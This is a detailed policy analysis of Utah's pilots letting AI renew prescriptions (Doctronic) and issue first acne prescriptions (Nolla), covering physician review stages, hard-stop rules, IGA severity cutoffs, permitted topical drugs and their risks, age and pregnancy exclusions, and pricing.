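The results support more renewals under physician review. They might also support a cautious second phase for common, low-risk drugs, provided the state first publishes the number of cases and the agreement rate for each drug group. They offer almost no support for first prescriptions, because Doctronic's AI never had to diagnose anyone or choose a drug during the pilot. Nolla's AI, which comes from a different company, has to do both.

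Utah can argue that it didn't need the renewal results to approve Nolla. In their answer to the Board, the directors described each agreement as a test of "one particular mode of delivery of regulated services". On this view, Nolla has to justify the acne pilot with its own rate of agreement with physicians, who check every prescription at first, and with a low-risk set of drugs. This defense is stronger than treating renewals as a first step that Utah had already completed.

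The pilot showed more about the regulators than about AI diagnosis. The Office collected monthly reports, removed flecainide after criticism and proposed closer checks on other drugs. It also let the service start without any data on renewals and, when it had some, released percentages without a total. This record matters for Nolla because the same two agencies supervise its pilot.

Michelle Mello, a health-policy scholar at Stanford, has warned of "scope creep", TechTarget reported. Once people have accepted an AI system, she argues, its vendor can change it significantly with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. Nolla's pilot doesn't quite fit, since it has its own contract and went through its own review. A closer match would be Doctronic loosening its AI to approve more renewals.

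### What happened when Doctronic's first term ended?

The first term of Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy ended around October 24, 2026, less than three weeks after Nolla's pilot began. The contract allowed one extension of up to 12 months. Doctronic had to request it by about September 24, and the Office had to decide before the first term ended.

Neither side appears to have announced whether the Office granted an extension. If it did not, the Division's promise not to take enforcement action has lapsed, and Doctronic can no longer rely on it to let its AI authorize renewals. The company would also have owed the Office a final report on any injuries, lawsuits and complaints by late November. If the Office granted a full extension, that report may not be due until November 2027, after the first year of Nolla's pilot.

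## Which decisions passed to the AI when Utah approved first prescriptions?

Nolla's AI decides whether a patient has acne, how severe it is, and which drug to use at which strength. In Doctronic's pilot, a clinician makes these decisions before the AI is involved. Both systems also check whether the drug is safe for the patient and decide whether to continue it. For Nolla's first 100 patients, though, the AI only makes recommendations, because two physicians must approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.

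The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy makes the same distinction between its renewal pilots and its care pathway pilots. A care pathway pilot lets an AI system "diagnose and treat a narrow set of protocolized conditions", meaning conditions that clinicians can handle by following a written procedure. A pilot's category depends on who first assesses the patient, not on whether the patient gets a drug, so the care pathway pilots also include Expect Fitness, whose AI will screen women's symptoms and choose their exercises.

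The Office says that care pathway pilots can also preserve continuity of care, presumably because one service assesses, treats and follows up each patient.

### From the questionnaire to the pharmacy

Nolla described the process in a blog post, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes. The company says it takes about 10–15 minutes to produce a treatment plan. Together with the state's answers and other news reports, the post gives this sequence:

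1. The patient downloads the Nolla Derm app, proves their identity and gives informed consent.
2. They fill in a questionnaire about their health, including their family history.
3. They scan their face from five angles with the phone.
4. The software analyzes the images. It identifies the acne, rates how oily the skin is and gives the acne a severity score, from clear skin to severe acne.
5. The software applies its hard stops. It blocks the request or passes it to a physician if the patient is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe or nodulocystic acne (deep, painful lumps and cysts), or has a contraindication or organ impairment.
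6. If no hard stop applies, the AI selects a treatment.
7. In the first stage, two Utah-licensed physicians independently review the prescription. If both approve, it goes to a pharmacy under the license and national provider number of a supervising physician.
8. The patient checks in every week through the app, and either continues the treatment or moves to a clinician.

In its answers, the state addressed the hard stops, the kinds of drugs and the physicians' approval, and confirmed that the AI may diagnose acne and grade its severity under a protocol. Details of the questionnaire, the scan and the weekly check-ins come from the company or from reporters who spoke to it. The oiliness rating and the severity score come from a Bloomberg report, which TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) summarized.

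The state can still enforce steps it doesn't describe in its answers. Nolla's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the company to follow the methods and safety protocols in its proposal, which is Schedule B of the contract. If the proposal promises weekly check-ins, for example, Nolla can't drop them without a written amendment signed by all parties. The company also can't use the state's relief to offer anything the proposal leaves out.

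Accounts differ on a few details. KSL reported that patients upload photos taken in different lighting, which may be another description of the five-angle scan. It also reported that prescriptions can go directly to patients or to a local pharmacy, but the state mentions only pharmacies. Nolla may use a mail-order pharmacy for patients who want home delivery.

Renewals are the least clear part of the process. ASCO AI in Oncology reported that patients can get both initial prescriptions and refills through the pilot. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, told KSL that patients who do well "keep moving along", while those who don't get the results they want "get bumped up to one of our clinicians". This suggests that the AI can continue a treatment that is working but not replace one that is failing. The Office doesn't discuss renewals in its answers about Nolla.

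When Nolla's AI renews a prescription, it may rely on its own diagnosis, whereas Doctronic's AI relies on one that a clinician made. In the last stage of the pilot, when physicians check only a sample, a patient could get a first prescription and several renewals without any clinician having confirmed that they have acne. If the AI mistook another condition for acne at the start, a renewal might repeat the mistake.

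### What it means to select a treatment

Nolla says its system can't write open-ended prescriptions or improvise treatments, ASCO AI in Oncology reported. It can only select from preapproved treatment pathways, using the facial images and structured clinical data (answers in a fixed format rather than free text). Each pathway is a set plan for a certain type of patient, so the AI's choice of pathway determines the prescription. For example, a pathway for patients with mild acne, mostly blackheads, and no allergies might specify a particular cream, its strength, and that it be used once a night.

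TechSpot reported that Nolla's AI chooses from eight approved treatments, whereas a general-purpose chatbot could suggest any drug at any dose, or make one up. If Nolla's AI could prescribe any of the eight alone or together, there would be 255 possible combinations, before counting strengths and schedules. Physicians can't sensibly review that many for every type of patient, but they can review a short list of plans. The AI can't prescribe a combination that isn't on the list, even though some patients would do best on one.

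The state supports part of the company's description. The Office names tretinoin (which unclogs pores), clindamycin (an antibiotic) and azelaic acid (which reduces inflammation) as examples of the permitted topical drugs, and says the AI may not order pills. So the list of drugs is closed, but that doesn't by itself determine which patient gets which drug. The company makes a stronger claim that the Office doesn't repeat in its answers, which is that the AI can only assign patients to listed pathways.

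Fadul, who is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, said that people are right to worry about medical AI that nobody can control, and that Nolla's program "was built to be the opposite". The company has a good case for the treatments, because even if the AI makes a mistake, it shouldn't be able to prescribe an opioid or ten times the normal dose.

The AI can still put someone on the wrong pathway. Rosacea, like acne, causes red bumps on the face, so a patient with rosacea could get a standard acne cream. A closed list limits how much harm such a mistake can do, but it doesn't make the mistake less likely.

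### Which parts are fixed rules?

A fixed rule always gives the same answer for the same input, and a reviewer can read it in advance. A learned model is software that has picked up patterns from examples, such as thousands of labeled photos. It gives estimates, and nobody can tell from reading it exactly when it will be wrong.

The Office describes Nolla's hard stops as automated rules. It also says that any future proposal for new prescriptions must "similarly demonstrate deterministic, rules-based guardrails", which implies that Nolla's guardrails fit that description. In its answers, the Office doesn't specify what kind of software analyzes the photos or selects the pathway.

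The photo analysis almost certainly uses a learned model, because nobody can write rules for recognizing a pimple from the colors of individual pixels. The software could choose the pathway with either a learned model or written rules, such as a simple table that matches a severity score and a set of answers to a treatment.

There is one hint that the system uses more than a table. According to a news summary reposted by the forum user Responsibility2nd (2026) in *Utah Clears World's First Autonomous (Acne) Prescriptions without Doctors*, the system must hand a case to a doctor if it can't "confidently select a treatment". A table has no degree of confidence, so this might point to a learned model. But the summary is third-hand, and the phrase could equally refer to confidence in the photo analysis.

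Physicians could check a table by reading it once and correcting any line they disagreed with, but they can judge a learned model only by its results on many patients. They should repeat that check whenever the company retrains the model. Whether retraining would require an amendment to Nolla's contract depends on how specifically the proposal describes the model.

Hard stops can also fail when a fixed rule is given a wrong input. The rule for severe acne applies above 3.5 on the Investigator Global Assessment (IGA), a scale on which clinicians rate acne, usually from 0 (clear) to 4 (severe). Clinicians normally give whole numbers, so for them "above 3.5" means 4. The decimal cutoff suggests that Nolla's software produces a finer score. If the software scores a severe case at 3.4, the patient will still get a prescription even though the rule was applied correctly.

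For the other hard stops, the identity check should show a patient's age fairly reliably. Nolla presumably learns about pregnancy, kidney disease and allergies from the questionnaire, so those rules work only if patients know the answers and give them. The Office says a mismatch in a patient's identity or record also triggers a handover in the prescribing pilots, but it doesn't say which records Nolla checks.

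### Doctronic and Nolla, decision by decision

Harry Saag argued for starting with renewals in *AI Prescribing Has Entered the Chat*, calling them "largely devoid of critical thinking" because a clinician has already diagnosed the condition, chosen a drug and confirmed that the patient initially tolerates it. Renewals require more thought than he suggests, but his list of what a clinician has already done is a good guide to what Nolla's AI has to do itself.

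The table shows who makes each decision before any physician reviews it. In the first stage of both pilots, physicians then approve every prescription.

| Decision | Doctronic (renewal pilot) | Nolla (care pathway pilot) |
|---|---|---|
| What condition does the patient have? | The clinician who first prescribed the drug | The AI, from photos and a questionnaire |
| How severe is it? | The earlier clinician; the AI asks whether the drug is working | The AI, which gives a severity score |
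| Which drug, at what strength? | The earlier clinician; the AI can't change either | The AI, from a closed list of topical treatments |
| Is the drug unsafe for this patient? | The AI, from a chat, pharmacy records and a drug database | The AI, using hard stops |
| Should treatment continue? | The AI, until the patient is due to see a clinician | Apparently the AI if the patient is doing well; otherwise a clinician |
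| Who handles exceptions? | A company physician | A company physician |

Utah's approval of Nolla let the AI diagnose the condition, judge its severity, and choose the drug and strength. The AI starts with no evidence of how the patient tolerates the drug. The weekly check-ins partly make up for this by giving the patient a chance to report a bad reaction soon after starting.

Nolla's AI makes more decisions than Doctronic's, but most of them are narrower. It covers one condition and, by TechSpot's count, eight treatments. Doctronic's AI has to account for the risks of about 190 drugs, many of which interact with one another. Checking whether a drug is still safe is probably harder for Doctronic's AI, even though it never has to make a diagnosis.

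Nolla's AI also has better evidence about the patient's condition because it has pictures of their skin. Doctronic's AI can't measure blood pressure and has to rely on what the patient types. But a Doctronic patient must already have a prescription, which shows that a clinician once thought the drug was suitable, while a new Nolla patient may never have been prescribed the drug.

Both companies have to provide a physician when the AI reaches its limits. The Office says that companies must treat a handover as the AI working correctly, and that a company "gains nothing by escalating less". The second claim is hard to believe for Nolla, because its patients pay a flat subscription and can message a physician at no extra cost, so each case the AI hands over takes up physician time without bringing in more money. This gives Nolla an incentive to hand over fewer cases, which the contract can't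 easily remove even if it requires handovers.

### Two illustrations

Both of the following patients are invented, as are their scores and the exact treatments.

**A patient who gets a prescription.** A 24-year-old man in Ogden has blackheads and inflamed pimples on his cheeks and forehead. He takes no other medicines, has no allergies and has never seen a doctor about his skin. He pays for the app, answers its questions and scans his face.

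The software identifies acne, rates his skin as oily and gives him a severity score of 2.8, which is moderate. It finds no hard stop. The AI assigns him to a pathway for moderate acne, which is a low-strength tretinoin cream at night.

For the first 100 patients, two physicians must each approve a prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second stage, the prescription would go straight to the pharmacy and a physician would review the case afterwards. In the third, a physician might never review it.

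Two weeks later, he reports at a check-in that his skin is dry and flaky, which is common with tretinoin. The AI or a clinician then has to decide whether this is ordinary dryness or a reason to stop. Fadul's comments to KSL suggest that a clinician takes over when patients aren't getting the results they want, but they don't make clear what happens when a patient has a mild side effect and is otherwise improving. If his skin clears up, the AI may be able to renew the prescription.

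A 29-year-old woman in Provo has almost the same skin and also scores 2.8, but she reports in the questionnaire that she is ten weeks pregnant. Pregnancy is a hard stop, so the AI can't prescribe for her and her case goes to a physician, however mild her acne is and however high the software's confidence in the diagnosis.

Doctors generally avoid tretinoin in pregnancy but consider azelaic acid acceptable, so the physician might prescribe a drug that is already on Nolla's list, which the AI can't do for this patient. The hard stop is stricter than it needs to be in her case, but it means nobody has to trust the AI to tell which drugs are safe in pregnancy.

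Now suppose she is three weeks pregnant and doesn't know it. She answers that she isn't pregnant, so the rule doesn't apply and the AI prescribes tretinoin. A doctor relying on her answer could easily do the same, although a careful one might ask whether she was trying to conceive. Whether the AI does as well as the careful doctor depends on what the questionnaire asks.

### What Nolla could already do in 2025

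Nolla was selling AI-supported acne treatment in the US a year before Utah approved the pilot. In September 2025, the company announced the launch of an app called Acne Care in more than 40 states (Nolla Health, 2025). The app cost $59 a month, according to *Nolla Health Gets $4.5M To Bring AI-Powered Dermatology Care Model to US* (Ostertag, 2025). The AI scanned the patient's skin, clinicians reviewed the treatment plan, and the company shipped the patient topical drugs.

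Nolla Health's App Store description of *Nolla Acne* gives a similar account. It calls acne "a solved problem" medically and says the difficulty is finding the right treatment for each person. Clinicians wrote the prescriptions, and regular scans tracked the patient's progress and showed when to check back with the clinicians.

Nolla offered the scans, the AI-supported plans and the creams before the pilot. It didn't need special permission for them because a licensed clinician decided what to prescribe and was responsible for the decision. The approval changed whether a clinician has to make that decision for each patient in advance.

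The change also takes effect gradually. For the first 100 patients, the pilot may involve more physician review than the 2025 service did, because two physicians must independently approve every prescription. Nolla gets the main benefit of the state's relief later, when the AI can send prescriptions without waiting for their approval.

The price has fallen much more than the level of review. Utah patients pay $4.99 a month, which ABC News described as a discounted rate. Using less physician time could eventually justify a lower price, but it can't explain this one, because physicians still check everything. Nolla may be accepting a loss on early patients to reach the later stages. The two prices may also cover different things, such as the cost of the drugs.

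### Was Nolla's AI the first to issue initial prescriptions?

Nolla is probably right that this is the first US pilot in which a state regulator has authorized AI to issue initial prescriptions. On October 5, however, the AI could only recommend a prescription, and two physicians had to agree before it went to a pharmacy.

The claim depends on the words "authorized by a state regulator". AI had already played a part in first prescriptions for acne elsewhere, including in Nolla's own service. Doctronic's *Can an AI Doctor Prescribe Acne Medication?* (2025), a blog post first published in October of that year, describes a process in which an AI assesses a patient's skin within minutes and a physician then spends 15–30 minutes with the patient. The physician chooses the drug and could prescribe pills as well as creams, a wider choice than Nolla's AI has.

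In January, Axios had already described Doctronic's renewals in Utah as the nation's first prescriptions from "a bot rather than a doctor", and Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) made a similar claim. Physicians were checking all of those renewals too. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania thought the renewal pilot had already "crossed a threshold" by in effect giving a medical license to something that isn't human. On that view, Nolla's pilot extends a change Utah had already made. But choosing a patient's first treatment is a different task from continuing one, so Nolla's pilot can reasonably be counted as a separate first.

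News reports differed in how they described the physicians' role. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) said that the AI would work under physician oversight. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) called the pilot the first "state-regulated path" and said that doctors must still review every case, which is true of the first two stages but not the third. TechSpot's headline made the opposite mistake, saying that the AI would prescribe "without direct human oversight", although the article explained that doctors would review the first 100 prescriptions before they went out.

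A month after the launch, Vohnoutka (2026) reported in *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* that an app in Utah could now identify acne and send its orders "straight to pharmacies", which no other state had allowed. This arrangement matches the second stage. Nolla says the first stage lasts at least four weeks, so the second could not have begun before November 2, two days before the article came out. Moving to the second stage would also have required 100 patients, good enough results and written approval from the state.

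Utah has since drafted definitions that make the claim easier to test. On November 24, 2026, the Office published draft language for a bill that would sort clinical AI into three classes, as Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reported:

- An assistive system can suggest a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider makes an "affirmative decision".
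- A directive system follows an approved protocol, and a provider reviews its actions only afterwards.
- An integrated autonomous system makes diagnoses, treats patients or writes prescriptions "without meaningful review".

For a review to be meaningful, a provider must evaluate the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches that patient.

The draft isn't law and the Office has asked for comments on it, but it fits Nolla's pilot well. In the first stage, the AI is assistive, as it was in Nolla's 2025 service. In the second, the AI looks directive, because the prescription goes out under a protocol and a physician reviews it later. In the third, nobody reviews most prescriptions, so the AI would seem autonomous.

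By these definitions, Nolla's AI starts issuing prescriptions in the second stage. Each one will still carry the name of a licensed physician, who may not have seen the case when the prescription goes out.

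## Why is the pilot limited to topical drugs and mild-to-moderate acne?

Utah limited Nolla's AI to creams and gels for mild-to-moderate acne mainly because a mistake in such cases rarely causes serious or permanent harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is less willing to test a use of AI as the potential harm from a wrong answer becomes more severe or harder to reverse. It says that "nothing is excluded forever", but it asks for more evidence as the risk rises.

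The rule is based on how bad a mistake would be, not how often mistakes happen. That is a sensible way to choose a first test, because the effects of tretinoin cream on someone who doesn't need it were already documented, while nobody could know the AI's error rate with real patients in Utah before the pilot.

### The limits and the reasons for them

The Office lists limits on both the drugs and the patients:

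- **Drugs.** The AI may prescribe only "first-line, low-risk topical therapies", such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not order oral drugs that act throughout the body, oral hormonal treatments, isotretinoin (once sold as Accutane) or controlled substances.
- **Patients.** The AI may not treat anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe or nodulocystic acne, a known contraindication or organ impairment.

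The Office mostly explains these limits together. It cites the greater responsibility of starting a treatment and its wish to keep AI within "low-risk, guideline-driven care". It also says its pilots so far have excluded unstable patients and higher-risk treatments that need continuous monitoring, which would include isotretinoin. Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that acne was a good place to start because topical prescriptions treat it well.

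Neither the state nor the company has publicly explained each exclusion. The medical reasons given below for the limits come from drug labels and dermatology guidelines, and officials may have had other reasons.

At least one limit, the rule on organ impairment, looks stricter than medically necessary. Kidney or liver disease can make pills dangerous because the body clears them more slowly, but very little of an acne cream reaches the blood. The rule may simply be a precaution, or it may have been carried over from pilots that involve pills. It does little harm, since few young adults with acne have failing kidneys and those who do can still see a physician.

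### What does an IGA score of 3.5 mean?

The Office draws the line for severe acne at a score above 3.5 on the Investigator Global Assessment (IGA). A clinician gives this score after looking at the whole face, without counting every pimple. Several versions exist. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has suggested one to companies testing acne drugs, and its grades run roughly like this:

| Grade | Name | What the face looks like |
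|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear | No blackheads, whiteheads or pimples |
| 1 | Almost clear | A few blackheads or whiteheads, and at most one small inflamed pimple |
| 2 | Mild | Some blackheads or whiteheads and a few inflamed pimples, but no nodules (deep, painful lumps) |
| 3 | Moderate | Up to many blackheads or whiteheads, some inflamed pimples and at most one small nodule |
| 4 | Severe | Many blackheads, whiteheads and inflamed pimples, and up to a few nodules |

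On this scale, the cutoff includes grade 3 and excludes grade 4. The half point may accommodate software that scores between grades, but it also affects averaged scores. If one physician scores a face at 3 and another at 4, the average is 3.5, which isn't above the cutoff, so the AI could still treat that patient. A more cautious rule would send patients who score exactly 3.5 to a physician.

A score of 3.5 has no agreed clinical meaning, because the scale defines only whole grades. Its meaning in the pilot depends on how Nolla set up its software. Two programs could both place a face between moderate and severe but score it 3.3 and 3.7, and only the 3.7 would prevent the AI from prescribing.

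It is also unclear how the Office handles nodules. It puts the score in parentheses after "severe or nodulocystic cases", so the score may be the test for both kinds of case. But on the FDA's version of the scale, a patient with one small nodule can still score a 3. A separate check for nodules would be safer, and Nolla's protocol may well include one.

The IGA leaves out other things that matter for treatment:

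- **The back and chest.** Many people with acne on the face also have it there, sometimes worse. Nolla's app scans only the face, so the patient would have to mention it.
- **Scars.** The score measures current acne rather than the damage it has already done.
- **Distress.** Two people with the same score can feel very differently about their skin.

The American Academy of Dermatology's *Guidelines of care for the management of acne vulgaris* (2024) recommends that doctors consider isotretinoin for patients whose acne is causing scars or seriously affecting their mental health, even if it doesn't look severe. A patient with a score of 2.8 and new scars would pass the pilot's severity rule, but the AI can't prescribe isotretinoin. The AI should hand over such patients too, but the published rules don't clearly require it.

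### How the permitted drugs compare with pills

The table compares the main oral treatments for acne with the three drugs that the Office names. It covers the concerns that matter most for an adult and is based mainly on US drug labels.

| Drug | Common side effects | Most serious concern | Does stopping the drug undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tretinoin (topical) | Dryness, redness, peeling, easier sunburn | Severe irritation; uncertain risk in pregnancy | Usually, within days or weeks |
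| Clindamycin (topical) | Dryness, irritation | Severe bowel inflammation, which is rare | Usually, but bowel inflammation may need treatment |
| Azelaic acid (topical) | Burning, stinging, itching | Patches of lighter skin, which are rare | Usually, but lighter patches may take longer |
| Isotretinoin (oral) | Very dry lips and skin, raised blood fats | Severe birth defects | No, for an exposed fetus |
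| Doxycycline (oral) | Upset stomach, easier sunburn | Raised pressure around the brain, which is rare | Mostly, but it can cause lasting loss of vision |
| Combined birth control pill (oral) | Nausea, spotting, headache | Blood clots and stroke | Not always |
| Spironolactone (oral) | Irregular periods, dizziness | High potassium; possible harm to a male fetus | Usually, but not for an exposed fetus |

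Acne begins when oil and dead skin cells plug a pore. Tretinoin, a derivative of vitamin A, makes those cells shed more evenly, so fewer plugs form. It often irritates the skin in the first weeks, and the acne may look worse before it improves. On darker skin, the irritation can leave brown marks that take months to fade.

Clindamycin is an antibiotic that reduces the bacteria in pores and calms inflammation. Of the three drugs, it is the only one whose rare side effects could put a patient in the hospital. Taken by mouth or injected, it can cause severe and even fatal inflammation of the bowel, and some cases are listed on the labels of the topical forms too. Under those labels, doctors should not prescribe it to anyone who has had ulcerative colitis, Crohn's disease of the small bowel or colitis caused by an antibiotic. An acne questionnaire therefore has to ask about the patient's history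 of bowel disease, and the patient has to understand why the question matters, even though it seems unrelated to acne.

Azelaic acid unclogs pores, acts against bacteria and fades dark marks. It is probably the mildest of the three. According to its label, doctors should watch patients with dark skin for patches that become too light.

Creams also suit a first test because most of the harm they do is visible or painful. A patient whose face is red and peeling can stop using the cream the same day and report the reaction at the next weekly check-in. High potassium, by contrast, may cause no symptoms until it is dangerous. Creams rarely interact with other drugs, so it matters less if a patient forgets to mention a medication.

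The drugs on the list are fairly ordinary acne treatments. The Academy's guideline strongly recommends topical retinoids (the family that includes tretinoin) and topical antibiotics combined with other drugs, and recommends azelaic acid less strongly. Insurers treat many of these drugs as initial treatments. University of Utah Health Plans, for example, asks on a form for acne coverage whether the member has already tried benzoyl peroxide, an antibiotic and a topical retinoid.

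Topical acne drugs carry little risk, but their benefit can also be modest. The label of Altreno, a tretinoin lotion, reports two trials in which treatment counted as successful if a patient reached grade 0 or 1 and improved by at least two grades. After 12 weeks, treatment had succeeded for about 17% and 20% of patients using Altreno, compared with 7% and 13% of those using the same lotion without tretinoin. Many others improved by less. Combining drugs works better, but a fair number of Nolla's patients will probably still have acne after three months, even if the AI makes no mistakes.

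### Why the AI can't prescribe pills

Oral isotretinoin is the clearest case for exclusion. It is the most effective acne drug and can clear severe acne for years, but roughly 20–35% of babies exposed to it in the womb have birth defects, including defects of the brain, heart and face. According to its label, this can happen at any dose, even after a short exposure. US prescribers must enroll patients in a federal safety program called iPLEDGE, which requires patients who can become pregnant to use contraception and take repeated pregnancy tests. Doctors also check blood fats and liver function. One wrong answer to a question about pregnancy could lead to a child being injured for life, so the drug is far from what the state's rule favors.

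The danger of isotretinoin comes largely from taking it by mouth. Dermatology Times (2026) reported in June that Clear Health had launched a topical isotretinoin for acne without iPLEDGE's requirements. The Office's ban names "isotretinoin (Accutane)", and Accutane was a pill, so it is unclear whether the ban covers the new product. Nolla's closed list settles the question in practice, because the AI can prescribe only the drugs on it.

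The case for excluding hormonal drugs is weaker. Combined birth control pills reduce acne by lowering the effect of male hormones on the skin. They also raise the yearly risk of blood clots from about 1–5 cases per 10,000 women who aren't pregnant and don't take them to about 3–9 per 10,000 users. The risk is much higher for some groups, such as smokers over 35, who shouldn't take them. Fixed rules could catch most of these patients, but only if the patients answered accurately, and a few of the errors could be fatal.

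Of the pilot's exclusions, oral antibiotics are the hardest to justify by the risk to the individual patient. Doctors routinely prescribe doxycycline to healthy adults, and serious reactions are rare. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that they hoped to expand into new prescriptions in low-risk situations, and gave antibiotics as an example. Still, an oral antibiotic affects bacteria throughout the body, and the Academy advises doctors to keep courses for acne short and to combine them with topical treatment. The insurer Univera Healthcare's *Clinical Review Prior Authorizations CRPA Rx* is far stricter about certain doxycycline tablets. It requires that the patient has severe acne, a prescription from a dermatologist, no success with a topical retinoid and an inability to swallow other forms of doxycycline. Because of that last requirement, the rule is probably more about price than safety.

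Utah does let AI handle some pills. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Doctronic's AI can renew birth control and blood thinners, and Legion Health's handles antidepressants such as SSRIs. Allowing AI to renew pills but limiting its first prescriptions to topical drugs is consistent, because some drugs are most dangerous when a patient first takes them. Clots from the combined birth control pill are most common in the first year. SSRI labels warn of suicidal thoughts in young people and call for the closest monitoring during the first few months. Someone who has taken such a drug for two years without trouble is already past much of that risk, while a patient starting it faces all of it.

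The limit on pills will matter more as Nolla tries to expand. The company is exploring birth control, and Fadul told KSL that he saw promise in urinary tract infections and flu. The usual treatments for all three include pills. Nolla and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy might be able to add drugs to the acne pilot by amending their contract, without waiting for a new law. But under the state's rule, good results with creams would be weak evidence for letting an AI start patients on hormones.

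### Why severe acne is different

Severe acne damages the deeper layers of the skin and can leave permanent scars. Creams alone rarely work well enough, so patients with severe acne usually need isotretinoin or another oral drug, which the AI can't order. The pilot would therefore have little to offer them even if the software assessed them perfectly.

The main danger is delay. Topical drugs usually take about 12 weeks to show their full effect, so a patient with deep nodules who starts on tretinoin may lose three months while new scars form. *A clinical evaluation of acne scarring and its incidence* (Layton, Henderson and Cunliffe, 1994) examined 185 patients and found that those who had waited longer for adequate treatment, up to three years, tended to have worse scars. The study can't prove that the wait caused the scars, but early treatment is a sensible precaution because scars are hard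 to repair.

A gentle cream can do lasting damage mainly by delaying proper treatment, because the patient believes they are already getting it and stops looking. The same applies when the software mistakes another condition for acne. The safety case therefore depends on the severity limit as well as on the drugs' side effects being reversible.

Many doctors see acne patients again only after two or three months. Nolla's weekly check-ins could shorten that delay, since an app that spots new nodules in week three could move a patient to a clinician sooner. But tretinoin often makes acne look worse at first, so the app has to distinguish a normal early flare from acne that is truly worsening. Waiting too long to refer a patient risks scarring, while referring everyone who flares would send many patients to physicians unnecessarily.

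### Clindamycin and antibiotic resistance

Topical clindamycin is the drug that fits the state's rule least well. The risk to any one patient is small, but each course gives skin bacteria a chance to become resistant, and resistant bacteria can spread to other people. The AI's correct prescriptions add to this harm as much as its wrong ones do, and the harm builds up slowly and is hard to reverse.

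Cheap and convenient prescribing could make the problem worse by increasing the number of people who use antibiotics. Checking whether physicians agree with the AI won't reveal this, because a physician may find each prescription reasonable.

Benzoyl peroxide can partly address antibiotic resistance because it kills bacteria without making them resistant. The Academy recommends combining it with topical antibiotics and advises against using those antibiotics alone. Benzoyl peroxide is available without a prescription, and some products contain both drugs. The Office doesn't name it among its examples, but that list isn't exhaustive, and Nolla's treatment plans may already include it. If they don't, the state should prohibit the AI from prescribing clindamycin without benzoyl peroxide, a rule that would be easy to write and audit.

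### Undisclosed pregnancy

The pregnancy rule works only if patients know they are pregnant. More than 40% of US pregnancies are unintended, and many women don't find out until several weeks in, when the baby's organs are already forming. If enough women use the app, it will eventually prescribe tretinoin to someone who is pregnant.

Topical tretinoin probably poses only a small risk to the baby if used during pregnancy. Doctors are wary of it because it belongs to the same family as isotretinoin, but the skin absorbs only a small amount. *Pregnancy outcomes following first-trimester exposure to topical retinoids* (Kaplan et al., 2015) pooled studies covering 654 exposed pregnancies and 1,375 unexposed ones, and found no clear increase in major birth defects. The estimate was imprecise, though, and the data were compatible with anything from about a one-third reduction in the odds to slightly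 more than a doubling.

The best argument for limiting the pilot to topical drugs is that the limit protects patients when another safeguard fails. The pregnancy rule, for example, can fail occasionally without making the pilot reckless, but the same failure would be disastrous with oral isotretinoin.

A topical drug may still be unsafe in pregnancy. Tazarotene, another retinoid for acne, comes as a cream, gel or lotion, and its labels say that pregnant women must not use it. The Office's examples don't include tazarotene. If Nolla's list does, the AI should at least require women who could become pregnant to take a pregnancy test first, as the labels advise.

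### Why are teenagers excluded?

The age limit excludes many people who have acne. The American Academy of Dermatology has long estimated that about 85% of people between 12 and 24 have at least some acne, and the pilot admits only those in that group who are 18 or older.

The pilot probably excludes minors because of concerns about consent, honesty and privacy, not because of the drugs. Many topical acne products are approved for patients from the age of 12, and some for younger children. But a parent usually has to agree to a minor's treatment, so the company would have to check who the parent is. A 15-year-old may also answer a question about pregnancy differently with a parent looking at the screen, and an app can't easily get the parent to step outside, as a doctor can. Storing face scans of children also raises privacy concerns.

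These are good reasons to start with adults, but not to exclude teenagers permanently. Fadul told KSL he hopes the program will eventually accept patients as young as 13. That would be a smaller medical change than adding pills, because the drugs would stay the same. Early treatment might also prevent more scars in teenagers than in adults.

Limiting the pilot to adults still leaves many potential patients. *The prevalence of acne in adults 20 years and older* (Collier, Harper, Cafardi and colleagues, 2008) surveyed about 1,000 people. Among people in their twenties, 51% of women and 43% of men reported having acne. Because adult acne is more common in women, the age limit may increase the share of patients who could be pregnant.

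### Is it worth $4.99 a month?

Even a low-risk pilot needs some benefit to be worthwhile, though not a large one. Utah officials and the company mostly cite better access to care. Zach Boyd, the Office's director, told KSL that the state has a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices. Luis Wenus, Nolla's chief executive, told ASCO AI in Oncology that AI matters most when it reaches people who would otherwise get no care.

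Dermatologists are hard to see. AMN Healthcare's *2025 Survey of Physician Appointment Wait Times* found that new dermatology patients waited an average of about five weeks in 15 large metropolitan areas, none of them in Utah. The news summary that Responsibility2nd reposted puts the price of a typical visit at $150–$300 without citing a source, and many insured patients pay much less. Nolla's app is still far cheaper and faster than a visit.

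But few people with mild acne need a dermatologist. A family doctor can treat it, and so can a clinician online:

- Twentyeight Health treats acne in Utah and says that prescriptions are typically ready at a local pharmacy within 24 to 36 hours.
- Nurx's *Prescription Skincare* has clinicians prescribe from photos. They can order oral antibiotics and birth control pills as well as creams.
- Amazon One Medical starts with an AI check-in, and then a human clinician reviews the request by message and decides on treatment. The drugs cost extra.
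- Zealthy's *An easier way to get prescription skincare treatments online* advertises a $20 dermatology consultation.

These are companies' descriptions of their own services, but they show that patients can already get an acne cream without an office visit. Curology (2026) also offers remote consultations and prescriptions for acne. Compared with these services, Nolla saves the patient some money and perhaps a day.

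The saving may be smaller than it looks. Four months of Nolla cost about $20, the same as Zealthy's advertised consultation, and a patient needs around three months to tell whether tretinoin works. Bruce gives Nolla's price as "starting at" $4.99, so some patients may pay more. If the subscription doesn't include the drugs, they could easily cost more than the subscription itself.

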